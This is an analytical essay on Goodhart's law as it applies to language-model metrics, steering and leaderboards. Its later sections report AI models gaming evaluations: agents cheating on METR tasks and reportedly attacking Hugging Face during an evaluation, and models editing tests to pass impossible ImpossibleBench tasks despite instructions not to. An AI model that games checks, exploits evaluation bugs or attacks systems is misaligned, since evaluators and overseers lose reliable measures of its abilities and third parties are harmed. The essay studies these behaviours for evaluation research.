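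### Stopping early

If the true score rises before it falls, the researcher can stop near the peak. The peak is at d = α/(2β), but she can estimate α and β only if she has the true score for some of the outputs.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that needs less. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true score. At each step, the researcher divides the gain in the proxy score by the change in behaviour, and stops when

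gain / change < s · sin θ,

where s is the fastest rate at which the proxy score can rise. With a perfect proxy, θ is zero and she never needs to stop. With θ at 30 degrees, she stops once the proxy rises at less than half its fastest rate.

This rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because it has to stop before any true score within the angle θ could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The guarantee disappears if θ is too small, and nobody knows the angle between a word count and how much a text is about weddings. A researcher could estimate that angle only by collecting people's ratings.

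Without such a rule, it is safer to have people read a sample at each strength and to stop when their ratings drop. If she waits for the gains in the proxy to shrink instead, she may get no warning. In Llama 1B, topic steering raised the average topic score by 0.02 from strength 0 to 1 and by 0.09 from 1 to 2.

Braun and colleagues also tried turning steering off for individual tokens. Before each token, they checked whether the model's activations already lay further in the steering direction than those of the average training example, and if so, they did not steer that token. For Gemma 4B on news articles, this reduced the loss of quality by about 0.1 without lowering the topic score, but the reported uncertainty is also 0.1. For the other properties, the method usually weakened steering.

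### Penalising KL divergence

When developers train a model on a reward, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

E[U] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where U is the proxy score, π₀ the original model and λ the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is the sum, over all possible texts x, of π(x) · log(π(x)/π₀(x)). The penalty should keep the model writing the kind of text on which the link between proxy and target property held.

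In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty helped no more than stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

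*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty can work. It treats the proxy score as true utility plus an error. If the error has a light tail and is independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. If the error has a heavy tail, one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the original model, but their true utility is no higher than that model's.

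Very rare, very large errors make this possible. Suppose the original model produces outputs with an error of a million with probability 10⁻¹², and a new policy produces them once in 100,000 texts. The average proxy score goes up by 10, and the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. More than 99.99% of the texts stay as they were, so the model is no more useful than before. With larger and rarer errors, the same gain requires even less divergence.

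Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would necessarily find such a policy. They examined two public reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Putting the best one in 1% of outputs would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. But they doubt that errors are independent of utility in practice, so their reassuring theorem may not apply to real reward models. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

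A bounded score such as the wedding count rules out the heavy-tailed case, but that doesn't make the KL penalty effective against spam. Any method that raises the share of completions with a listed word from 2% to 90%, as steering did on GPT-2, requires a KL divergence of at least 3.2. Suppose the original model writes "wedding" forty times in a row with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A policy that did this in 4.5% of completions and left the rest unchanged would match the steered model's average of about 1.8 listed words, at a KL divergence of only 1.9. If developers trained on the count with a KL penalty, spam would therefore reach the same average with a smaller penalty.

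*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* mentions a proposal to use the chi-squared divergence, which penalises making rare texts common much more heavily than KL does. In this example, the chi-squared divergence would be about 40 for the first change and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for the spam. Kwa and colleagues are more cautious about replacing KL. They showed that heavy-tailed errors cause the same failure when someone selects outputs above a high score, without any penalty.

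The researcher could also cap the score at three listed words per completion. Forty repetitions would then count as three, so the spam policy would average only about 0.14. But any text with three listed words, including an article on divorce law, would get the maximum score.

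## Causal Goodhart: raising the measure without its cause

Three wedding words in a text are good evidence that it is about a wedding, but not if the researcher put them there herself. This can happen even when the score is neither extreme nor high by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant trace the failure to the intervention itself, which can break the relation between measure and goal even when the person intervening understood that relation perfectly. Their example is someone who uses wind speeds to plan windmills and then builds so many in one area that the wind there changes.

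### Finding the words and adding them

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ordinary texts are about weddings. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 contain at least three listed words, and that 40 of those are wedding texts. A researcher who picks a text with three listed words then has an 80% chance of getting one about a wedding. Now she appends "wedding" three times to all 1,000. Every text has at least three listed words, but still only 5% are about weddings. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks something that a person has brought about,

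P(wedding text | count ≥ 3) = 0.80, but
P(wedding text | do(count ≥ 3)) = 0.05.

At least three things can raise the count. In a causal diagram, each would have an arrow pointing to it:

- Topic → listed words. It is hard to describe a wedding without words such as "bride".
- Length → listed words. A longer text has more places where a listed word can occur.
- Word-boosting rule → listed words. A script can insert the words, or make them more probable while the model writes.

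If the researcher changes the prompt to "Describe your sister's wedding", she changes the topic, and the words change as a result. If she asks for texts twice as long, the count rises but the topic stays the same. A script that appends words to finished texts also raises the count without changing the topic. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this use of a script metric manipulation, which they compare to a teacher who simply changes the grades.

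A rule that acts while the model is writing is harder to judge. If it makes the model write "wedding" early, that word can turn the rest of the text towards weddings. This adds a fourth arrow to the diagram, from the listed words back to the topic, and only experiments can show how strong that effect is.

Even changing the prompt weakens the measure, much as in the benign Goodhart effect described earlier. Once every prompt asks for a wedding, the remaining differences in the count come mostly from length and vocabulary.

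### A biography and a wedding story

Two of the invented texts used earlier to test the word list have 16 words each. One is the biography of a railway worker who "married in 1931", and the other is the story of the late bride and the groom who ate a mint. The table shows what happens to each text if the researcher appends "wedding" three times, or doubles its length by adding text that uses listed words at the same rate.

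| Text | Listed words | Length in words | Rate per 100 words | About a wedding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 1 | 16 | 6.3 | No |
| Biography, "wedding" appended | 4 | 19 | 21.1 | No |
| Biography, doubled | 2 | 32 | 6.3 | No |
| Wedding story | 2 | 16 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Wedding story, "wedding" appended | 5 | 19 | 26.3 | Yes |
| Wedding story, doubled | 4 | 32 | 12.5 | Yes |

Doubling the biography raises its raw count to that of the original wedding story. The rate per hundred words corrects for this because it stays at 6.3 however long the biography gets. The rate doesn't correct for the appended words, which raise the biography above the original wedding story on both measures.

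The rate can also penalise a good text. If the second half of the wedding story described the meal and the speeches without using a listed word, the rate would fall to 6.3, the same as the biography's, although a reader would still say the story was about a wedding.

The layer sweep on GPT-2 held every completion at 40 tokens, so longer texts can't explain the rise in wedding words. But a fixed length doesn't rule out the vector directly boosting those words, and it did act very strongly on the token "wedding". Methods designed to boost only the words can help show whether such boosting also changes the topic.

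### Pushing a word list through the activations

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, built one for GPT-2, using a version with 345 million parameters. They defined each topic by a list of words w₁ to w_k. Before each new token, they added up the probabilities that the model gave to the listed words and took the logarithm:

log p(topic | text) = log Σ p(wᵢ).

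They then calculated how to change the model's stored activations for the earlier text to raise this number, shifted them that way in three to ten small steps, and sampled the next token. The list is the only part of the formula that concerns the topic, despite the notation on the left, so the formula is close to the word-count metric applied one token ahead.

Left unchecked, the method soon produces unrealistic text, so Dathathri and colleagues also kept the altered probabilities close to the original ones, partly with a KL penalty. In some runs they generated several texts, threw out the repetitive ones and kept the one with the highest score on the list. They used seven topics, such as science, religion and space, and 20 opening phrases. People who didn't know which method had produced a text judged its topic and rated its fluency from 1 to 5, with 420 texts per method:

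| Method | On topic | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 |
| Ordinary GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 |
| Shifted activations | 46.9% | 3.39 |
| Shifted activations, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 |

Making the listed words more likely raised the share of texts that human readers judged to be on topic by about 36 percentage points. Using the same word list to select from ordinary texts added less than five points, probably because GPT-2 rarely writes about a given topic unprompted. If the ratings of different texts are independent, the drop in fluency from 3.60 to 3.39 is more than three standard errors, but the drop from 3.60 to 3.52 could be chance.

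About half of the texts were still off topic, though. In one published sample, the model, steered towards space, wrote about an alleged attack by Islamic State fighters, drones in combat and then "space technology research by Russian and American space companies". The word "space" would raise this text's score on a word count, but most of the text is about war.

Dathathri and colleagues also noticed that related words outside the list became more common. In a science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appear before the first listed word, "laws". The model hadn't yet written a listed word that could have influenced them, so if steering caused them, it must have done so by changing the activations. But GPT-2 could have written "question" without steering, and a few highlighted samples aren't enough to show how often this happens.

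They compared their method with weighted decoding, which leaves the activations alone and raises the listed words' probabilities at the output. Judges found 35.7% of its texts on topic, against 47.8% for shifted activations in the same comparison, and rated its fluency at 3.48 against 3.87. They explain the difference by saying that weighted decoding can't make related words outside the list more likely. They give no count of such words, and the claim seems too strong, since the model reads each boosted word before it predicts the next one. The 35.7% is about three times the share for ordinary GPT-2. Those two shares come from separate comparisons, and the results for shifted activations varied by about eight points between comparisons, but the gap between weighted decoding and ordinary GPT-2 is much larger than that.

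### Boosting topic words at the output

A more recent study examines boosting at the output in more detail. Braun, Mucsányi and Bahrainian (2025), in *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization*, changed the logits of topic words while a model summarised news articles. (Braun and Bahrainian also worked on the later study of steered summaries.) A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. They represented each topic by its top 25 words in a topic model and tried three rules:

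- *Constant shift* adds a number c to the logit of every topic token.
- *Factor scaling* multiplies each of those logits by a factor α.
- *Threshold selection* looks for topic tokens that already have at least a probability θ, and raises their logits to the highest logit of any token plus a bonus β.

It is easy to calculate what a constant shift does. If the topic tokens together have probability P, then after the shift they have

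P′ = P·eᶜ / (1 − P + P·eᶜ).

Suppose the topic words start with a combined probability of one in 10,000, as they might in the middle of an unrelated sentence. A shift of 5 raises this to 1.5%, a shift of 10 to 69% and a shift of 12 to 94%. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that summaries consist almost entirely of topic words once the shift exceeds 10.

Factor scaling was flawed because the same factor had opposite effects on the two models. Multiplying a negative logit by 2 makes it smaller, and Gemma 2B's logits were mostly negative while Llama 3 8B's were positive. Whether the factor raised or lowered the logits, higher topic scores generally came with lower quality scores.

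Threshold selection did best. Lowering θ raised all the topic scores without meaningfully reducing the quality scores. The method acts only where a topic word already fits the sentence, so it is less likely to put one in the wrong place.

These results are strong evidence that the rules raise the use of topic words, but weak evidence about whether the summaries focus more on the topic. Of the three topic scores, which the later study also used, the lemmatised and tokenised scores mainly count the same 25 words that the rules boost. The dictionary score can also reflect words outside the list, but the boosted words still affect it. Nobody read the summaries to judge their topic, and Braun and colleagues didn't count related words separately. The tests covered only 25 to 50 articles per setting, although summaries of 80 to 90 tokens left little room for differences in length.

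The quality scores measure how closely a summary matches one that a person wrote about the chosen topic. If boosting had made the summaries much more about that topic, the scores should have risen. But BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which looks for shared sequences of words, stayed level under a constant shift. This is a reason to doubt that the summaries' focus changed much, but not proof, because these scores may be too coarse to detect a change of emphasis.

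Even an ordinary request can raise a topic's word count without making the text focus more on that topic. When Braun and colleagues put the topic's 25 words in the prompt and asked the models to focus on them, the topic scores roughly doubled. But the models often began by repeating the instructions, including those words, which must explain some of the increase. The repetition probably doesn't explain all of it, because the scores for the article's other main topic fell.

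A simple guard is to split the word list, boosting "wedding", "bride" and "marry" and counting "groom", "honeymoon" and "ceremony", which the rule doesn't touch. If the counted words also become more frequent, the effect has spread beyond the boosted words. The wedding vector passes a rough version of this test. It was made from the word "wedding" alone, yet "ceremony" and "photographer" were among GPT-2's most probable next tokens. The test can still mislead, because "bride" makes "and groom" more likely in any sentence, so the researcher should count words that don't form stock phrases with the boosted ones.

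### Answer length as a proxy for quality

Length is a nuisance when someone counts wedding words, but people and models also treat it as a sign of quality. Gao and colleagues use over-long answers as an example of extremal Goodhart, and they also use length to illustrate causal Goodhart. If being informative makes answers both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Optimising against that reward model then makes answers longer but no better.

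Whether length indicates an informative answer depends on how the answer became long. Someone who picks the longest of ten ordinary answers to a question will tend to pick an informative one, as long as informativeness is what made it long. Length stops indicating informativeness when training or an instruction makes the model pad its answers.

AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chat models, shows how much an intervention on length can matter. The tested model and a baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. Another GPT-4 Turbo judges each pair of answers and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate. The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because people in the designers' data had shown similar biases.

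In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same models to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one, though its abilities hadn't changed. Some of the difference may be real, since a detailed answer can be more useful, but an evaluator ranking models doesn't want one sentence in the prompt to matter this much.

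### Taking length out of the score

Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a sum of terms into a probability, to the judge's preferences:

P(win) = logistic( model term + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + instruction term ),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The model term reflects how much better the tested model is than the baseline. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. In the middle term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the hundredth. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the middle term to zero and average the resulting probabilities.

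For example, suppose the model term is −0.5, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero and the tested answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is tanh(1), or about 0.76, so the model wins with probability logistic(0.26), or 57%. Without the length term, it wins with probability logistic(−0.5), or 38%. The regression attributes the whole difference to length.

| Model | Win rate, concise | Win rate, detailed | Adjusted, concise | Adjusted, detailed |
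|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 0613 | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The adjustment worked well for the first two models. For GPT-4 0613 and Claude 2.1, a gap of about 12 percentage points remained, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo the gap grew slightly. The improvement looks larger in the summary figure, where variation between prompts falls from 25% to 10%, because that figure is relative to the average score and the adjustment raised most of the averages. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that length instructions could raise a model's adjusted win rate from 23% to 29%. It argues that many questions have no well-defined expected length.

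The adjustment also created a new way to get a high score. If someone cuts a model's bad answers down to a few characters and keeps the good ones whole, the regression attributes the losses to length. This raised GPT-4's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on φ so that the regression would attribute losses to the model first. This reduced the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted score.

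To check the rankings against human opinion, they compared them with those on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Agreement with voters also doesn't prove that a score is free of length bias, because the voters may share that bias.

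### Length and style on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS (2024) presented at the time, adopted its own adjustment in August 2024. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β so that

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B).

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for the differences between two answers in token length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. They divided the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

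Length had a much larger effect than formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the regression to emoji and the emotional tone of an answer. The coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times the 0.029 for headers. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose.

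Such adjustments have since become a regular part of public rankings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes a leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Arena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, publishes leaderboard data for ten arenas. Four of them (text, vision, search and documents) have versions with and without style control. Readers can compare the two to see how much a model's rank depends on the adjustment, although neither version is simply the true ranking.

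### When the adjustment removes real quality

An adjustment for length can remove quality along with bias, because the regression measures only how much more often longer answers win. In the example above, a model's chance of winning fell from 57% to 38% after the adjustment removed the length term. The numbers would be the same if the judge ignored length and the extra words gave an explanation the user needed. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Their data are observational, so they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

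The objection is strongest when the evaluator wants to know which model people would rather use, because if users like full answers, fullness is part of what she is trying to measure. It is weaker when she wants to know which model is more often correct, because padding doesn't correct a wrong answer. Dubois and colleagues list the equal-length comparison as a simplifying assumption. A model that gives short answers to simple questions and long answers to hard ones may be using length well, and comparing it at the baseline's length leaves part of that skill unmeasured.

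A randomised experiment would separate the effects better than a regression. A researcher could take a set of answers, add sentences without new information to a random half, and ask people or a model to judge them all. Any gain for the padded answers would be bias. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. But padding can also make an answer tedious, so a trial might find no preference for padded answers because the bias and the tedium cancelled out.

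## Adversarial Goodhart: gaming by developers and by models

So far, the researcher herself has made the word count unreliable, by selecting on it, pushing it too far or inserting words. Often somebody else produces the texts and has their own reasons for wanting a high score. This is adversarial Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant call the person using the measure the regulator and the other party the agent. In the wedding case, the regulator is the researcher, and the agent could be a hired writer, a company or a model.

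### The subtypes

In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent makes its own selection, knowing that the regulator will later select on the metric. The regulator offers no reward. Suppose the researcher collects wedding stories from the web by keeping the pages with the most listed words. A bridal shop that knows this can fill its advertisements with those words, and she ends up collecting advertisements instead of stories.

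Manheim and Garrabrant name one form of this after Campbell's law and give a simple model of it:

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A · X.

G_R is how much a page is about a wedding, M_R is the researcher's count, and X is the error in the count. G_A is how well the page promotes the shop, and M_A is the product of G_A and X. The shop publishes pages with a high M_A. M_A is high when a page promotes the shop and has too many listed words for its topic. It is also high when both factors are negative, as on a page that harms the shop and has too few listed words. If X averages zero and is independent of G_A, then M_A and G_A are uncorrelated over all pages. But the researcher discards pages with low counts, and most of the pages she keeps have a positive X. Among pages with a positive X, a high M_A means that the page promotes the shop.

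In a *cobra effect*, the regulator does offer a reward. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. If the researcher pays writers for each listed word, one writer may add a paragraph of listed words to every story. This is a *normal cobra effect*, because the writer changes a cause of the count that the researcher had assumed would stay the same. Another writer may send her the ten stories with the highest counts out of a hundred old ones. This is a *non-causal cobra effect*, in which the agent's selection produces regressional or extremal Goodhart.

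*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* calls the adversarial category extremely broad compared with the others. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* says the list of subtypes is incomplete and focuses too much on one agent and one regulator. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) later drew up a list for multi-agent systems that includes coordination failures and accidental steering.

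The category is still useful because an agent can adapt when the metric is repaired. If the researcher adds a check for repetition, a steering vector does not change, but a writer paid by the word will start to vary the sentences.

### Does the agent have to understand the measure?

Gao and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial Goodhart" for a model that "actively manipulates the proxy", and they judged the models of 2022 too weak to do so. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial misalignment also requires the agent to know how the regulator will select. Under these strict definitions, gaming a measure requires some understanding of it.

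Their cobra effects suggest a looser answer. In a cobra effect, the regulator adds the metric to the agent's goal, and the agent then does whatever raises the metric. Training does much the same to a model, whether or not the model represents the metric.

Suppose a developer trains a model to maximise wedding words, and the model then writes "wedding" forty times in reply to any prompt. On the loose answer this is adversarial, because the model pursues the count while the developer wants wedding stories. On the strict answer it is extremal Goodhart, because the model writes texts full of "wedding" as a result of their scoring well during training, and would keep doing so if everyone stopped counting. The strict answer seems better here, since the loose one makes almost all training on a proxy adversarial and so distinguishes very little.

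A researcher could test whether the model understands the measure by telling it that the script now counts football words. If the model keeps writing "wedding", it is acting out of habit. If it switches to "referee" and "penalty", it is using information about the measure, although it may have taken her remark as a request. The case for gaming would be stronger if the model could also explain that she wants readable stories, but wrote them only when it expected a person to read them.

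METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, monitored the reasoning that newer models write out before they act, and concluded that the models were aware their cheating was unwanted. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, METR (2026) reported that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how a benchmark's scorer worked. Both findings rest partly on interpreting what models write, which may not fully reflect what caused their behaviour.

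The measure fails whether the model games it out of habit or by using information about it, but different safeguards work in each case. A habit shows up in almost any sample of texts, so reading twenty is enough to find it. A model that uses information about the measure may behave well whenever it expects a person to read its output, so this check could miss it.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

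Companies that build models know how leaderboards work, so when they game one, it is adversarial on both answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated voting on Chatbot Arena. They combined records of about two million comparisons between models, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025.

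"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some providers tested many private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and did not have to publish the scores of the ones they dropped. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for vision models. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site, so the team has an interest in the matter.

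Singh and colleagues then submitted variants of their own:

| Submitted | Scores | Gap | Other models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 and 1069 | 17 | 4 |
| Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 and 1097 | 38 | 9 |

The identical copies' scores can differ only by chance. Their margins of error were about 20 points, and if those are 95% intervals, the standard error of the gap is about 15. A gap of 17 is therefore unremarkable, as the site's operator pointed out, though it moved the model past four competitors. The gap of 38 is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably not all due to chance.

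A simulation gave larger gains, but Singh and colleagues describe it inconsistently. In one passage, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh's team chose arbitrarily.

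### How much of the gain is luck?

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operator's side, separates two gains that the simulation had combined. A provider that tests many variants may find one that voters really prefer, and may also pick one whose score was lucky. Let σ be the standard error of a score and τ the standard deviation of the variants' true scores. As with the twenty steering vectors, the share of the winner's expected lead that is luck is

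σ² / (σ² + τ²).

A 400-point gap on the Arena's scale corresponds to odds of ten to one, so for evenly matched models, a score based on n votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical variants would score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above their average. LMArena did a similar calculation with its own data and got about 11 points.

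Under these conditions, luck alone therefore adds about a dozen points. Suppose that the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, a figure invented for this example. With 3,000 votes each, the top-scoring variant should lead the average by about 33 points, 5 of them (15%) from luck. With 1,000 votes each, the lead should be about 37 points, 13 of them from luck. People outside the companies don't know the real spread, so they can't calculate luck's share for Meta's 27 variants.

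LMArena adds that fresh votes keep arriving after a release, so the part of a score that is due to luck shrinks. It promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. It also says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider may submit variants if there is capacity, and that it helped Cohere test nine. In an earlier reply, it had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases. The programmer Simon Willison found that reply disappointing because it skipped the main complaint, that companies could test dozens of models, release one and quietly drop the rest.

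The operator is largely right about luck, and fresh votes are the right way to correct for it. Its further claim, that any sizeable boost must come from a substantially better model, is weaker because the votes measure what voters like. If the variants differ in length, emoji and cheerfulness, the provider will find the style that voters like best, and more votes won't show that the answers are no more correct. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped when LMArena adjusted its ranking for style and tone.

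Private variants also give a provider more of the site's questions to train on. Singh and colleagues report that going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from none to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result doesn't show a gain on the Arena itself. ArenaHard correlates with the Arena at 98.6%, but training on Arena data could weaken that correlation.

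### Leads that hidden variants could explain

A reader who sees one published score can't tell how many variants the provider tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden variants a provider could have tried with its published lead still statistically significant. To pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, a model must lead its rival by 1.64 standard errors if the provider made a single attempt, and by about 2.90 if it picked the best of 27 independent attempts.

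Variants of one model aren't independent, because they tend to get the same questions wrong, and near-identical variants add few chances of a lucky score. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones. An outsider can't measure how similar the hidden variants are, so the method reports the largest number of variants a lead would survive at each assumed degree of similarity. The similarity is easy to get wrong even with all the data. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 over all test questions pooled but only 0.46 for the score the leaderboard would rank by, because the smaller of two benchmarks contributed most of the random variation in that score.

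They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed benchmarks instead of votes. In 391 of the pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead failed even the test that assumes a single attempt, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. One lead of 3.01 standard errors, on a later version of the board, survived every adjustment they report. Hidden selection therefore matters mainly for the few leads that look solid, because the data don't support the order of most neighbouring models even without it.

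### Three time horizons for one model

When a model games a test, its result can depend on how the evaluator scores the gaming. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the model completes with a given probability. METR calculates the 50% horizon from more than a hundred software tasks.

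In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The horizon then depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
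|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A simplified example shows how the scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose the probability of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

P = logistic( b · log₂(h/t) ),

where h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls with each doubling of length. Suppose also that b is 0.5, and that a model attempts ten tasks of 16 hours each. It solves four properly, fails two and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40% and the formula gives a horizon of 9 hours. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the rate is four out of six and the horizon is 42 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is 109 hours. Four runs move the horizon twelvefold,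 because success falls slowly with length and a modest change in the rate shifts the crossing point by several doublings.

The right way to score runs in which a model cheated depends on whether it would have solved the tasks without cheating, which nobody observed. If it cheats only on tasks it can't solve, counting those runs as failures is correct, and discarding them inflates its score. If it cheats on tasks it could have solved, the usual rule of counting those runs as failures understates its ability.

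METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The usual rule depends on METR detecting the cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. In January, METR (2026) had already estimated that the error was usually a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models, for which few of the tasks were hard enough.

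METR nevertheless judged that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend.

### Coding tests that contradict their instructions

In METR's tasks, someone has to decide whether each suspicious run was cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed most of that judgement by making tasks that a model can't pass honestly. They took problems from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, so a test might require f(2) to be 5 when the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5.

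The models could read and edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues instructed them not to edit the tests, to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. An ideal model would therefore score 0%. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded altered tests that the original fix or the unchanged code could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting ones, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Models cheated far less on the LiveCodeBench puzzles, where GPT-5 passed only three of the 103 one-off versions (2.9%). More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models are more than a year old, but METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the problem hasn't gone away.

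GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles with a loose prompt and on 1% with the strict one. One loose prompt asked it to pass all the tests, but the rate was still above 85% with another that didn't, so obedience to that request probably doesn't explain the cheating. The drop to 1% suggests that GPT-5 could often recognise the contradiction and act on it, and that its cheating wasn't a fixed habit. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt reduced its cheating only from 66% to 54%.

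Some passes may result from misunderstandings. One model defended its code by saying it kept compatibility with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented the excuse or misread the task. Ordinary coding benchmarks may encourage this behaviour, since flawed tests sometimes require things the description leaves out.

Zhong and colleagues also found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. If the same holds for METR's tasks, some of the cheating runs that METR counted as failures were on tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could have solved. That would make the 11.3-hour figure too low, but the two sets of tasks and models are too different to say by how much.

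### Held-back tests

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. Performance on the original, solvable tasks also fell, because models, like programmers, use tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but they still cheated in other ways. Letting a model stop and call for a human reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

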